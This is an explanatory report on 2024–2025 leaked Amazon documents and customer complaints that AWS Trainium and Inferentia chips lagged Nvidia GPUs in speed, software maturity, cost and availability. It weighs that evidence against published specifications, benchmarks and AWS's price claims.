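# Reports that AWS Trainium chips lagged Nvidia GPUs, 2024–2025

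## Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and why Amazon wanted customers to switch

Trainium is a family of chips that Amazon designs for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, rents them to customers alongside graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. In 2024 and 2025, Business Insider reported, based on confidential Amazon documents, that customers found Amazon's AI chips slower, harder to use or harder to get than Nvidia's.

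Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses, made the best-known complaint, comparing the first two generations of Trainium with Nvidia's H100. Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, raised similar concerns. But Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and in which Amazon has invested billions of dollars, adopted Trainium on a very large scale.

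### What the chips do, and how a buyer compares them

An ordinary processor carries out varied instructions a few at a time. A neural network requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers, and most of these calculations don't depend on one another. An AI accelerator is a chip with many arithmetic units that do these calculations in parallel. GPUs were originally designed for computer graphics, which requires similar arithmetic. Amazon designed Trainium for neural networks from the start, with one engine for multiplying matrices and others for simpler operations.

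Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. To train a model, the chips run examples through a network, measure the error in its output, slightly adjust its weights (the network's internal numbers), and repeat. Training the largest models can occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Schultz's *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies* (Amazon, 2026). Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or draw a picture. One inference costs very little compared with a training run, but a popular product needs millions of them a day. Even in 2019, before chatbots, customers told AWS that inference could make up as much as 90 percent of their machine learning spending, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Update*.

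*AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes the two phases of inference with a language model. In "prefill" the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In "decode" it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for every token it has to reread the model's weights and its record of the conversation from memory. The arithmetic units often sit idle while this data arrives, so decode speed is often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. An operator can share each reading of the weights among many users, which raises the chip's total output, but no single user gets an answer sooner and some wait longer.

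Chip speed can mean at least two things. Throughput is the amount of work a chip does per second, and latency is the delay before a user gets a response. A chip can do well on one and badly on the other.

Amazon could truthfully advertise good price-performance even if customers were right that its chips were slow. Suppose a chip does half as much work per hour as an H100 and rents for 40 percent of the price. It then does 25 percent more work per dollar, which is what buyers mean by better price-performance. A company with a big training job might rent twice as many of the slower chips and still save money. This only works up to a point, because chips in a large group lose time exchanging results, and Amazon conceded when it launched Trainium2 that simply enlarging a cluster eventually stops making training faster. A company whose customers are waiting for a chatbot to reply may not benefit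 at all, because two slow chips do not automatically produce the next word sooner than one.

Software and availability also affect what a chip is worth to a customer. If engineers need months to make a model run on a cheaper chip, the cost of their time can outweigh the savings. A chip's speed does not help customers who cannot get it, and availability in a cloud varies by region. When Amazon made Trainium2 generally available, customers could rent it in only one AWS region, in Ohio.

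Throughout the period of the complaints, customers could only rent Trainium chips, by paying for servers that AWS calls instances. People often refer to the chips by the names of these instances. Trn1 and Trn2 instances hold the first and second generations of Trainium, and P5 instances hold Nvidia's H100. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon now plans to sell Trainium3 outside its own cloud in 2027.

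### From Annapurna Labs to Trainium

Annapurna Labs, the unit that designs the chips, began in 2011 as a start-up founded by three veterans of the chip companies Intel and Broadcom. Amazon bought it in 2015 for about $350 million, for reasons other than AI. Goldman (2025) recounts in *Inside Amazon’s stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet* that Annapurna's early work for Amazon was on specialized chips for storage, network traffic and routine computing. One product, Nitro, handles networking and security, which frees a server's main processor for the customer's work. In 2018, AWS introduced Graviton, a general-purpose processor, as an alternative to Intel's.

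Amazon announced its first AI chip, Inferentia, in November 2018 (AIwire, 2018). Andy Jassy, who then ran AWS, said that Nvidia and others had concentrated on training, so AWS would build a better chip for inference, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Amazon Web Services Unveils Custom Machine Learning Inference Chip*. Customers could rent it from 3 December 2019, when AWS published *Introducing Amazon EC2 Inf1 Instances*.

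Trainium took longer to reach customers. Amazon announced it in December 2020 and offered a preview a year later, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS makes Trainium EC2 instances generally available*. It opened to all customers on 10 October 2022 (Amazon, 2022). Trainium2 followed in December 2024. Amazon declared Trainium3 generally available in December 2025, though Jassy has since said it first shipped at the start of 2026.

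| Chip | Sold mainly for | Announced | On general sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferentia | Inference | November 2018 | December 2019 |
| Trainium (also called Trainium1) | Training | December 2020 | October 2022 |
| Inferentia2 | Inference | Late 2022 | 2023 |
| Trainium2 | Training and inference | 2023 | December 2024 |
| Trainium3 | Training and inference | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| Trainium4 | Training and inference | December 2025 | Planned for 2027 |
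| Trainium3SR (Trainium3 paired with a fast-memory chip) | Low-latency inference | December 2026 | Limited preview only |

The gap between the last two columns helps identify which chip a complaint concerns. News reports often date Trainium to 2020, but it went on general sale 22 months after it was announced. A complaint that Amazon recorded before December 2024 is almost certainly about the first Trainium or one of the Inferentia chips, unless the customer had early access to Trainium2. Trainium3 reached the market only as the period of the complaints was ending, so the complaints are not evidence about that chip.

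In 2022, Amazon promised that Trainium would cut the cost of training by up to 50 percent compared with its P4d servers, which use Nvidia's A100. Cohere made its comparison with the H100, which is a generation newer.

### The money in replacing Nvidia

AWS had already replaced one supplier, Intel, whose processors filled its servers in its early years. With its own processor, Graviton, AWS could pay for design and manufacture and keep the profit that Intel would have made. Business Insider's *Inside Amazon's Struggle to Crack Nvidia's AI-Chip Dominance*, published in 2024, attributes part of AWS's profitability to this substitution and describes Trainium and Inferentia as an attempt to repeat it. Jassy, by then Amazon's chief executive, drew the same parallel in his 2026 letter to shareholders. He wrote that 98 percent of the thousand largest customers of AWS's computing service used Graviton,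 and that AI chips were following "the same story arc".

The sums at stake with Nvidia are larger. Goldman puts the price of an Nvidia AI chip at up to $40,000, and a single data center may need tens of thousands of them. At the top price, 10,000 chips cost $400 million. AWS earns revenue when it rents these chips to customers, but the rent has to cover Nvidia's profit before Amazon makes any of its own. In his letter, Jassy expected Trainium, at scale, to save tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and to earn an operating margin on inference several percentage points higher than other companies' chips would. These are a chief executive's forecasts to his shareholders, made two years after the first complaints became public, and they assume that customers will adopt Trainium.

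Because of that assumption, a working chip was not enough for Amazon. Designing an accelerator costs roughly the same whether AWS rents out a thousand of them or a million, so every customer who switches lowers the cost per chip. Nvidia's GPUs were also scarce in 2024, even for AWS, and a customer who moved to Trainium would free GPUs for somebody else. Amazon never proposed to stop buying from Nvidia. As late as December 2026, AWS said it would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Amazon wanted customers with no strong reason to insist on Nvidia to take the cheaper chip, on which it would earn a better margin.

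In 2024, Business Insider pointed out a weakness in the parallel with Intel. AWS was the pioneer of cloud computing when it challenged Intel, and other companies built on its standards, but in AI, Nvidia had set the standards years before Trainium existed. A year later, Goldman reported that Daniel Newman, head of the analyst firm Futurum Group, called Graviton a big success but said it was too early to judge the AI chips, which had done best inside Amazon.

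### CUDA, Neuron and the cost of moving

Nvidia's standard software platform is CUDA, launched in 2006. It consists of programming languages, developer tools and libraries of ready-made routines for Nvidia's GPUs. Amazon's counterpart is Neuron, which dates from the first Inferentia chip in 2019. Neuron contains a compiler, which translates a model into instructions for Amazon's chips; a runtime, which executes those instructions; and tools for measuring how long each step takes.

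Most AI developers write little CUDA code. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, an open-source toolkit, and the framework passes each operation to the software for whatever chip is present. If Neuron supports every operation in the model, moving it should be easy. Amazon has always presented it that way, and promised "minimal code changes" when it announced Trainium in 2022. That is true for a small, standard language model. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Inf2 Instances for Low-Cost, High-Performance Generative AI Inference* gives an example in which a programmer loads one extra package and adds one command to compile the model.

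Training asked for more. AWS's *Developer Guide for Training with PyTorch NeuronX*, which covers the first two generations of Trainium, lists what a programmer had to alter in a training script:

- direct the model and its data to a different kind of device;
- insert a command at the end of each training step, telling Neuron to compile and execute the work so far;
- replace the standard command that updates the weights, so that chips working in parallel stay in agreement;
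- remove PyTorch's usual wrapper for spreading a job over several chips, and set up Neuron's method instead.

None of these takes more than a few lines. Adjusting to how the program behaved was harder. PyTorch on a GPU normally runs "eagerly", performing each operation as soon as the program reaches it. Under Neuron it ran "lazily", collecting operations into a plan that it compiled and executed later. Printing an intermediate result to check on training, which is harmless on a GPU, forced Neuron to stop and execute the plan early. The code still gave correct answers, but the interruption could slow the whole run.

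Companies that had tuned their models for speed faced a bigger job. They often write their own kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on the chip as efficiently as possible. A CUDA kernel divides its work among blocks of threads, which are small streams of instructions that run at the same time. A kernel for Amazon's chips has to cut data into tiles with one side fixed at 128 elements, explicitly move each tile from main memory into a small memory on the chip, compute, and move the result back. *NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AWS employees, says this "differs fundamentally" from CUDA's approach. Engineers therefore have to redesign a CUDA kernel for Trainium rather than translate it.

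Tang and colleagues also measured how hard such kernels are for an AI model to write. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 150 kernel-writing tasks. It wrote a correct kernel for 6 percent of them on a single attempt, and for 77 percent when it had up to ten turns to compile its code, test it on a first-generation Trainium server and try again. The test covered only correctness, so a passing kernel might still be slow, and there was no matching set of CUDA tasks to show how much of the difficulty is specific to Amazon's chips. The researchers say that no public training data existed for these kernels, whereas CUDA has decades of development behind it. Human engineers in 2024 faced the same shortage of examples and had no agent to help them.

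Amazon has since rebuilt much of this software. In December 2025 it announced TorchNeuron, which connects PyTorch to its chips and lets PyTorch run operations eagerly, as it does on a GPU. According to AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?*, a standard PyTorch model now runs on Trainium2 or Trainium3 once the programmer sets the device to "neuron". If Neuron lacks an operation, the server's ordinary processor runs it and the programmer gets a warning, instead of the program stopping. TorchNeuron is still in public beta. Amazon has withdrawn support for the older training method, so customers who had learned it have had to change their code again. The complaints of 2024 and 2025 concern the older software.

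Snowflake, a data company and a large AWS customer, trained its language model Arctic on P5 instances, which use Nvidia's chips, "because we had architected it on CUDA", its chief executive Sridhar Ramaswamy told Business Insider. Ramaswamy also thought Nvidia was years ahead on cost and performance. Even if the chips were equal, a customer used to Nvidia's would have reason to stay, because training runs are long and expensive, and a fault halfway through on an unfamiliar chip can wipe out the savings from switching.

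Moving a model to Trainium takes about the same number of engineers whether the company rents a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, but the saving grows with every chip. If Trainium cut a $1 million computing bill by 30 percent, the $300,000 saved might not pay for the engineers. The same cut to a $1 billion bill would save $300 million, enough to pay for a large team of specialists with most of the money left over. One would therefore expect a buyer on Anthropic's scale to put up with software that Cohere or Snowflake had good reason to avoid, even if all three were judging the same chip.

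## What Amazon's internal documents recorded, and how Amazon answered

Business Insider published two articles on the documents, and Amazon replied to both. The first appeared in late May 2024, about half a year before Trainium2 went on general sale, and covered the original Trainium and the Inferentia chips. The second, published in the second half of 2025, added complaints about Trainium2.

### The usage figures for 2023

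In April 2024, Amazon employees assessed how much AWS's customers used each kind of AI chip, Business Insider reported. They found that among AWS's largest customers in 2023, Trainium's adoption rate was 0.5 percent of the rate for Nvidia's GPUs, and Inferentia's was 2.7 percent of the Nvidia rate.

Both figures are ratios of Amazon chip use to Nvidia chip use, not market shares. These customers used one unit of Trainium for every 200 units of Nvidia, and one unit of Inferentia for every 37. The article does not give the unit. If Amazon counted hours of chip time, an hour on a slow chip counted the same as an hour on a fast one. If it counted spending, the ratio understated use of the cheaper chip. But Trainium's ratio, reported as 0.5 percent, would be small in any reasonable unit.

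Trainium became generally available in October 2022, so 2023 was its first full year, and few companies move a big training job to a new chip that early. This explanation doesn't apply to Inferentia, which customers had been able to rent since 2019. Running a finished model on a new chip is also usually easier than training one.

Amazon's spokesperson did not dispute the figures in the replies Business Insider printed. The spokesperson said AWS had been building up GPU capacity for a decade, which contributed to "very large usage" of Nvidia's chips. Because Amazon's own chips were relatively new, the spokesperson said, AWS judged them by total usage and customer feedback, both of which were "growing well", rather than by their share of the work.

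Trainium use can grow even if its ratio to Nvidia use is tiny or shrinking. If Trainium use doubled from 5 units to 10 in a year while Nvidia use tripled from 1,000 to 3,000, the ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.33 percent. Something like this may have been happening, since Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue more than three times that of a year before.

Amazon's executives had been more upbeat in public. On an earnings call in April 2024, the month of the assessment, Jassy called demand for AWS's custom chips "quite high", and his shareholder letter that year named Snap, Airbnb and Anthropic as early customers. Demand can be high for a new product and still be very small next to demand for GPUs, so his remark didn't strictly contradict the assessment, although Business Insider thought it did. But an investor who heard Jassy would hardly have guessed a ratio of one to 200. Stacy Rasgon,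 a chip analyst at Bernstein Research, told Business Insider he knew of nobody using AWS's chips in large volumes. Anthropic was a weak counterexample then, because its investment deal with Amazon required it to use them.

### The GPU shortage and the revenue at risk

According to one of the documents, AWS did not have enough Nvidia GPUs to meet demand, and some of its largest customers still would not take Amazon's chips. As a result, AWS delayed services and put millions of dollars of potential revenue at risk. The size of AWS's GPU fleet explains why Nvidia use was large, but not why customers passed over Trainium when GPUs ran short.

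The sum is small for AWS, whose AI products were on course to bring in several billion dollars that year, by Jassy's account. The customers' refusal is more significant, because turning down a substitute during a shortage means accepting a delay, while a buyer who does so when the preferred product is plentiful may only be following habit. AWS discussed spreading work across regions and selling Nvidia capacity in more flexible, higher-priced blocks. Both remedies would stretch the supply of GPUs, but neither would have moved customers to Trainium.

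Some of these customers had tried Inferentia and told Amazon that it lagged Nvidia's GPUs on performance and cost efficiency. Employees escalated the performance problems internally. Business Insider reported no other complaints from the 2024 documents about the speed or cost of Amazon's hardware. The documents recorded low use of Trainium and difficulty with its software, but the claim that Trainium itself was slow came a year later.

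Amazon's own teams also used Nvidia GPUs. Early in 2024, its retail division built a model for an image-creation tool on a cluster of V100, A10 and A100 GPUs, and the internal document on the project did not mention AWS chips. In a talk that January, James Hamilton, a senior vice president, described a project that used 13,760 A100s. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem because the A100 was on the market more than two years before Trainium, and Hamilton's team may have chosen it before Amazon offered a chip for training.

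One person familiar with the matter told Business Insider that Amazon saw a big enough opportunity at the cheaper end of the market, even if that meant leaving the most demanding customers to Nvidia for now. If so, low use among the largest customers was partly a result Amazon had accepted. An internal sales guideline fits this account, since it encouraged salespeople to offer more affordable AWS chips alongside high-end Nvidia GPUs.

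### "Friction points" and a missing training method

In the documents, Amazon employees repeatedly named CUDA as the biggest obstacle to Amazon's chips. "Early attempts from customers have exposed friction points and stifled adoption," they wrote. They also wrote that Neuron's setup "prevents migration from NVIDIA CUDA" and expected only modest adoption unless Neuron came closer to matching CUDA's capabilities.

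The employees' most specific example is a request from Meta, Netflix and other companies for a training method called fully sharded data parallel (FSDP). They wrote that these companies would not "even consider" Trainium for training without it.

FSDP is used to train models too big for one chip. In the simpler method, distributed data parallel (DDP), every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the training data. After each step, the chips average the adjustments they calculated, so the copies stay identical. *Scale LLMs with PyTorch 2.0 FSDP on Amazon EKS*, an AWS guide written with Meta's PyTorch team, notes that DDP requires the whole model to fit on one GPU.

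Under FSDP, no chip keeps a full copy of the model. According to Ohio Supercomputer Center's *HOWTO*, the method splits the model's weights, the gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights) and the optimizer states (running records the training procedure keeps for each weight) among the chips. When the calculation reaches a layer, the chips send one another the missing slices. Each chip assembles the whole layer, applies it to its own data and then discards the slices it received.

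A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 1,120 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80. Splitting that memory across 64 chips reduces it to 17.5 gigabytes per chip, plus room for the data being processed, but the chips have to communicate much more.

AWS's public documentation confirms the complaint. The *PyTorch Neuron (torch-neuronx) release notes* (2025) list DDP and FSDP as unsupported in the package for PyTorch 2.1 released on 1 April 2024, the same month as the internal assessment. The entry was still there on 24 June 2025. By then the package had supported Trainium2 for six months, so customers who moved to the newer chip with this software faced the obstacle that Meta and Netflix had described.

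Developers could still train large models on Trainium. The same notes refer to a method that splits up only the optimizer states, and to AWS's own library for distributed training, with a tutorial for a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. A company with no existing training code could use these, but one with years of code written around FSDP would have to rewrite and retest that code for a chip it had not yet decided to adopt.

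The release notes describe other problems. In April 2024, training Stable Diffusion with the PyTorch 2.1 package crashed the compiler, and AWS advised customers to go back to an older version of PyTorch. According to Business Insider's sources, Stable Diffusion was one of the open-source models Amazon was then prioritizing. A year later training worked, but it still crashed if the programmer used a common technique for saving memory. Another fault, from September 2024, could do more damage because it didn't cause a crash. The language model RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on a standard test, reached 68 percent accuracy when AWS expected 89. A customer who did not know the expected figure might have blamed the model or the data.

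The notes list specific faults in Neuron that support what employees wrote about "friction points." But every platform of this kind has a list of bugs, including Nvidia's, so the notes can't be used to measure how far Neuron was behind CUDA.

Amazon's spokesperson answered that AWS was not necessarily trying to match CUDA with Neuron. The spokesperson called CUDA an "essential tool" for working with GPUs, but one "uniquely focused on Nvidia's hardware", and said AWS preferred to give customers a choice rather than force them to switch. The spokesperson added that AWS had partnered with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and helped found OpenXLA, an open-source machine learning project, to make its chips easier to use.

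The spokesperson's answer conflicts with the internal document on this point. The employees wrote that adoption would stay modest unless Amazon got closer to parity, while the spokesperson said parity might not be the aim. Amazon has since built the features Meta and Netflix asked for. AWS says TorchNeuron supports both DDP and FSDP on Trainium2 and Trainium3.

Snowflake's decision to train Arctic on Nvidia's chips belongs with the software complaints. Ramaswamy cited familiarity with CUDA and the risk of costly surprises, but did not describe a test in which Trainium performed worse. Unlike the article's anonymous sources, he spoke under his own name.

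### Cohere and Stability AI

Business Insider's 2025 article was based on a confidential Amazon document from July of that year. Cohere had found that Trainium and Trainium2 were "underperforming" the H100, according to TelecomLive's summary of the article, *Amazon “grateful” on customer feedback on its AI chips vs Nvidia’s*. Cohere's access to Trainium2 was "extremely limited", and service disruptions were frequent. Amazon and Annapurna Labs were investigating the "performance challenges" but had made only "limited" progress.

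The published accounts don't explain what "underperforming" meant. They don't specify the model, the task, the number of chips or any test result, or whether Cohere was training models or running them. If the word meant that one Trainium2 chip did less work than one H100, Cohere's finding is compatible with Amazon's claim, which was about work per dollar. The finding contradicts that claim, and with it the main reason to rent the chip, if the word meant less work per dollar.

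The result for the first Trainium is unsurprising, since Amazon had pitched that chip against the older A100. The finding about Trainium2 matters more, because Amazon was selling that chip as an alternative to current GPUs.

The software version could also have affected the result. In September 2024 AWS changed one default setting in Neuron, which made training BERT-Large, an older language model, about 20 percent faster on a first-generation Trainium server. In 2025 a new version of PyTorch slowed BERT training by about 10 percent until AWS fixed the fault in June. Cohere may have measured a weakness in Trainium2 or in the early-2025 version of Neuron. These would need different fixes, but a customer choosing a chip that month would have had little reason to care about the difference.

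The report that progress was "limited" is stronger evidence than the complaint, because customers sometimes blame a supplier for their own configuration mistakes. Amazon's own staff judged that the unit that designed the chips was working on the problem and had not solved it.

Stability AI's complaint was narrower. It found that Trainium2 had worse latency than the H100, which made it less competitive on speed and cost, Business Insider reported. Latency can affect the cost of running an image generator because the model refines a picture in a series of steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so different chips can't work on different steps of the same picture at once. If a picture takes 30 steps, it is ready in 1.5 seconds at 50 milliseconds a step and in 2.1 seconds at 70 milliseconds. A service that promises pictures within two seconds could not use the slower chip alone,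 however low its rental price. It would have to split each step across several chips and pay for all of them.

Cohere's complaint about limited access is better explained by who was first in the queue than by the quality of the chip. Trainium2 had been on general sale for seven months by July 2025, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had expected Amazon and Anthropic to be the main users of the largest Trainium2 systems. Jassy later described Trainium2 as "largely sold out", according to Network World's *AI demand is so high, AWS customers are trying to buy out* (2026). The queue doesn't explain the disruptions, which waste time that the customer has paid for when they are frequent, because a long training run that loses a server usually has to stop and restart from its last saved copy.

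Amazon replied that it was "grateful" for customers' feedback. This does not show whether the complaints were accurate or still current.

### How much weight the documents can bear

The complaints do not all fall on the same chip.

| Complaint | Inferentia chips | Trainium (first generation) | Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Unnamed customers | Cohere | Cohere; Stability AI, on latency |
| Cost | Unnamed customers | None reported | Stability AI |
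| Software | "Compatibility gaps" with open-source frameworks | The same gaps; Meta, Netflix and others, on FSDP | None reported |
| Availability | None reported | None reported | Cohere, on access and disruptions |

FSDP was still missing in June 2025, so the gap in the software row for Trainium2 doesn't mean the software was fixed. Cohere and Stability AI had presumably got their models running, since they were able to compare the speed. Companies that gave up earlier, or never tried, would not appear in a record of performance problems.

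Internal documents are useful evidence because the employees were writing for colleagues who could check the figures, and they had no reason to make Amazon's chips look bad to the public. Several of their statements went against the company's interest. But candid documents can still be one-sided. An employee who wants more engineers for Neuron has reason to stress the harm its faults cause, and staff escalate problems far more often than they report satisfied customers. Somebody also chose which documents to leak, and a single outlet chose which sentences to print. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how many customers the documents covered or how many of those customers were satisfied.

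Amazon made a general argument against relying on leaked documents in October 2025, when its spokesperson Kelly Nantel responded to a report on plans to automate warehouses. PR Daily's *The Scoop* quotes Nantel as saying that leaked documents "often paint an incomplete and misleading picture of our plans". Nantel added that thousands of internal documents of varying accuracy circulate in the company at any time, according to CE Report's *Amazon responds to misleading job loss claims*. This is a good reason not to treat a draft plan as a decision. It is a weaker objection to the usage ratios, which measure past use and which Amazon's spokesperson explained without denying. It applies to Cohere's complaint, an employee's record of a customer's findings, more than to the ratios but less than to a draft plan.

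The software complaint has the best support from outside the leak. AWS's release notes and Ramaswamy's account support it, as does SemiAnalysis, whose engineers tried out Trainium3 for a couple of weeks in 2026. Chen and Patel (2026) wrote in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Trainium had historically been great for inference but a poor fit for research training, because researchers constantly change their models and need software that covers many functions. They found the new software much better but still "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

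Chen and Patel's praise for Trainium at inference seems to conflict with Stability AI's complaint about latency, but both may be right. Chen and Patel's example is Anthropic, which runs language models, and a chip that suits those may suit an image generator less well.

The complaints about speed and cost have weaker support from outside the leak. Ramaswamy thought Nvidia might be years ahead on both, but Business Insider printed no measurements from Snowflake. Scott Bickley, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Network World that Cohere and Stability AI prefer Nvidia's mature tools and "superior chip designs", and cited problems with AWS's service and availability. His account matches Business Insider's report so closely that it may repeat it, so it can't count as independent confirmation.

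Customers quoted on AWS's website report the opposite. Karakuri, a Japanese company, says Trainium cut the cost of training its language model by more than half, with consistent availability. Dean Leitersdorf, chief executive of the video company Decart, describes early tests with up to four times as many frames per second as top GPUs, twice the cost efficiency, and a delay of 10 milliseconds instead of 40. He does not name the GPU he compared against. AWS chose these customers because they were pleased, and the July document recorded Cohere because it was dissatisfied.

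## What specifications and benchmarks show about the gap

### Trainium2 and the H100 on paper

Published specifications support Cohere's finding that Trainium2 was slower than the H100, at least for arithmetic. The Trainium2 figures below and the H100's link speed come from *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024). The other H100 figures come from Nvidia and are for the version in AWS's P5 instances.

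| Per chip | Trainium2 | H100 | Trainium2 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, trillion 16-bit operations per second | 667 | 989 | 0.67 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 96 | 80 | 1.20 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 2.9 | 3.35 | 0.87 |
| Links to nearby chips, gigabytes per second each way | 640 | 450 | 1.42 |

Amazon's launch announcement advertised a higher arithmetic speed of 20.8 petaflops for a server of 16 Trainium2 chips, or 1,300 trillion operations per second for each chip. That figure is for 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones and which Trainium2 processes about twice as fast. The H100 also doubles its speed with 8-bit numbers, so the relative gap stays the same. Trainium2 looks faster if its 8-bit speed is compared with the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

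The gap depends on the job. If both chips ran at their peak, Trainium2 would take 48 percent longer than an H100 on work limited by arithmetic, such as reading a long prompt, but only 16 percent longer on work limited by memory bandwidth, such as writing the answer token by token. An image generator works on every part of the picture at once in each step, so it is usually limited more by arithmetic than by bandwidth. That may be why Stability AI complained of latency while companies running language models were satisfied.

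Trainium2's lead in link bandwidth is smaller than it looks. Each chip connects directly only to its neighbours, at up to 128 gigabytes per second per neighbour, and data for a more distant chip has to pass through others. H100s in a server connect through switches, so one GPU can use its full 450 gigabytes per second to reach any of the other seven. But the largest Trainium2 systems join 64 chips with their direct links, while Nvidia's fast links connected at most eight GPUs in the H100's generation.

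Patel and colleagues judged the first Trainium more harshly, finding it and Inferentia2 uncompetitive for training and running leading generative models because of weak hardware and poor software. The links between chips were too slow for training in particular. Amazon had mostly used these chips for simpler models, such as credit card fraud detection, and for inference, including more than 80,000 of them for a shopping assistant on Prime Day 2024. This assessment came seven months before Amazon recorded Cohere's complaint, so it independently supports the part of the complaint about the first Trainium.

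### Why customers don't get the peak speed

A peak figure assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy, but the units have to wait for data when a job performs too few calculations on each byte it fetches. Trainium2 can do about 226 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, and an H100 about 300. A job that needs only 100 operations per byte leaves both chips partly idle, but it uses a larger share of Trainium2's peak.

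Patel and colleagues thought this balance might suit newer language models. Many of these are "mixture of experts" models, which divide part of the network into specialized blocks and send each token through only a few of them. The chip still has to load the weights of every block that any token needs, so it fetches more data for each calculation. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains that Epoch AI, a research group, now also considers memory and communication between chips when it compares hardware for inference, rather than arithmetic alone.

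Peak specifications leave out other effects of Trainium's design. Amazon had to fix the proportions of the chip's separate engines years before it knew which models customers would run. If a model needs a lot of one operation, the other engines have to wait for the one that performs it. But Trainium2 has dedicated communication cores, while an Nvidia GPU uses the same cores to communicate and to calculate, so engineers have to tune the split. According to Patel and colleagues, when one chip in a 64-chip Trainium2 system fails, none of the 64 can do useful work.

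Software is probably the biggest reason customers' experiences with Trainium differ. Until late 2025, PyTorch programs ran on Trainium through a connector called PyTorch/XLA. Meta, where PyTorch began, made little use of the connector itself, so teams at AWS and Google did most of the maintenance, and many bugs remained. The connector handled simple models but often failed on those whose code took different paths depending on the data. Anthropic's programmers could avoid it by writing instructions for the chip directly, but few other customers had anyone who could do that.

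In August 2026, SemiAnalysis measured an extreme case of the software effect on the MI355X, a chip from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports results for the language model GLM-5.3 running on the chip with SGLang, an open-source serving program. At high speeds per user, the chip was so inefficient that its output would have cost more than Nvidia's even if the hardware had been free. With AMD's own serving program, the same chip and model did more work per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 over part of the speed range. The chip's specifications could not have predicted both results, because the hardware was the same in each test.

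A hypothetical example shows how this could reconcile AWS's claims with Cohere's experience. A chip with 67 percent of a rival's speed at half the price does 1.34 times as much work per dollar (0.67 ÷ 0.5). If immature software lets a customer reach only 60 percent of that speed, while the rival still runs at full speed, the chip does about 40 percent of the rival's work at half the price, or 0.8 times as much per dollar.

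The first result is 34 percent better than the rival and the second is 20 percent worse, although the hardware and price are the same in both cases. AWS could get the first result when testing a model its engineers had tuned, and Cohere could get the second when running its own code. The chip breaks even at about 75 percent of its potential, so a moderate improvement in software would change which chip was the better buy. The speed of 0.67 matches the arithmetic row of the table, but the half price and 60 percent figures are assumptions.

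### AWS's price claims

When Trainium2 went on sale, Amazon claimed 30 to 40 percent better price-performance than its "current generation" of GPU instances, P5e and P5en, which use Nvidia's H200. Cohere's complaint compared Trainium2 with a different Nvidia chip, the H100.

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, with 141 gigabytes at 4.8 terabytes per second. If a Trainium2 and an H200 reached the same share of their peak performance, AWS would have to rent out the Trainium2 for around half the price of the H200 for its claim to hold on work limited by arithmetic, and for about 45 percent of the price on work limited by memory bandwidth. Those discounts are plausible, but the claim can't be checked because AWS did not say which model it ran, for what task, or how it measured the result.

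Two customers in the launch announcement gave their own figures, which were for planned rather than measured savings. Poolside, which builds AI models for programming, expected to save 40 percent compared with P5 instances, which use Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Databricks, a data company, hoped to lower its customers' costs by up to 30 percent.

In March 2025, a longtime AWS customer described a much larger discount to The Information, saying AWS had recently offered Trainium servers that would provide the same computing power as H100s "at 25% of the price". Some outlets that repeated the story changed its meaning. The summary of TechRadar's *And so it begins* describes a 25 percent saving, while the body gives the figure as 25 percent of the cost.

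The Information's version is correct because it is the original report, which TechRadar was retelling. A 25 percent saving would buy a third more work per dollar, which AWS was already advertising in December, while a quarter of the price would buy four times as much. Only the larger reduction would justify The Information's description of a new strategy of "sharply undercutting" Nvidia.

At such a discount, with four times the computing power per dollar, the chips could lose nearly three quarters of their potential to bad software before their price advantage disappeared. In the calculation above, the limit was almost a quarter. However, a discount doesn't pay for the engineers who move the code or make slow responses faster. The evidence for the discount is one unnamed customer's account of a sales pitch, and AWS may not have offered the same terms to others. If AWS did have to go that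 low, the advertised 30 to 40 percent was probably not persuading enough customers.

### Trainium2 against Nvidia's next generation

By the time of Cohere's complaint, the H100 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel et al., 2025) compares Trainium2 with the GB200, from the generation after the H100. The GB200 can do 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 3.7 times as many as Trainium2, and has 2.75 times the memory bandwidth. Nvidia also links 72 of these GPUs in one system, which has 3.1 times the memory bandwidth of a linked Trainium2 system.

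The study then divided each chip's performance by its total cost of ownership, an estimate of what a cloud company spends to buy, house and power it. Nvidia still had a large lead on the cost of useful training arithmetic, but Trainium2 was "highly competitive" on the cost of memory bandwidth and of producing a million tokens.

Both results can hold because the GB200's lead is larger in arithmetic than in bandwidth. Trainium2 provides more arithmetic per dollar only if it costs less than 27 percent as much as the GB200, but it provides more bandwidth per dollar at anything below 36 percent. Between those prices, it offers more bandwidth per dollar but less arithmetic.

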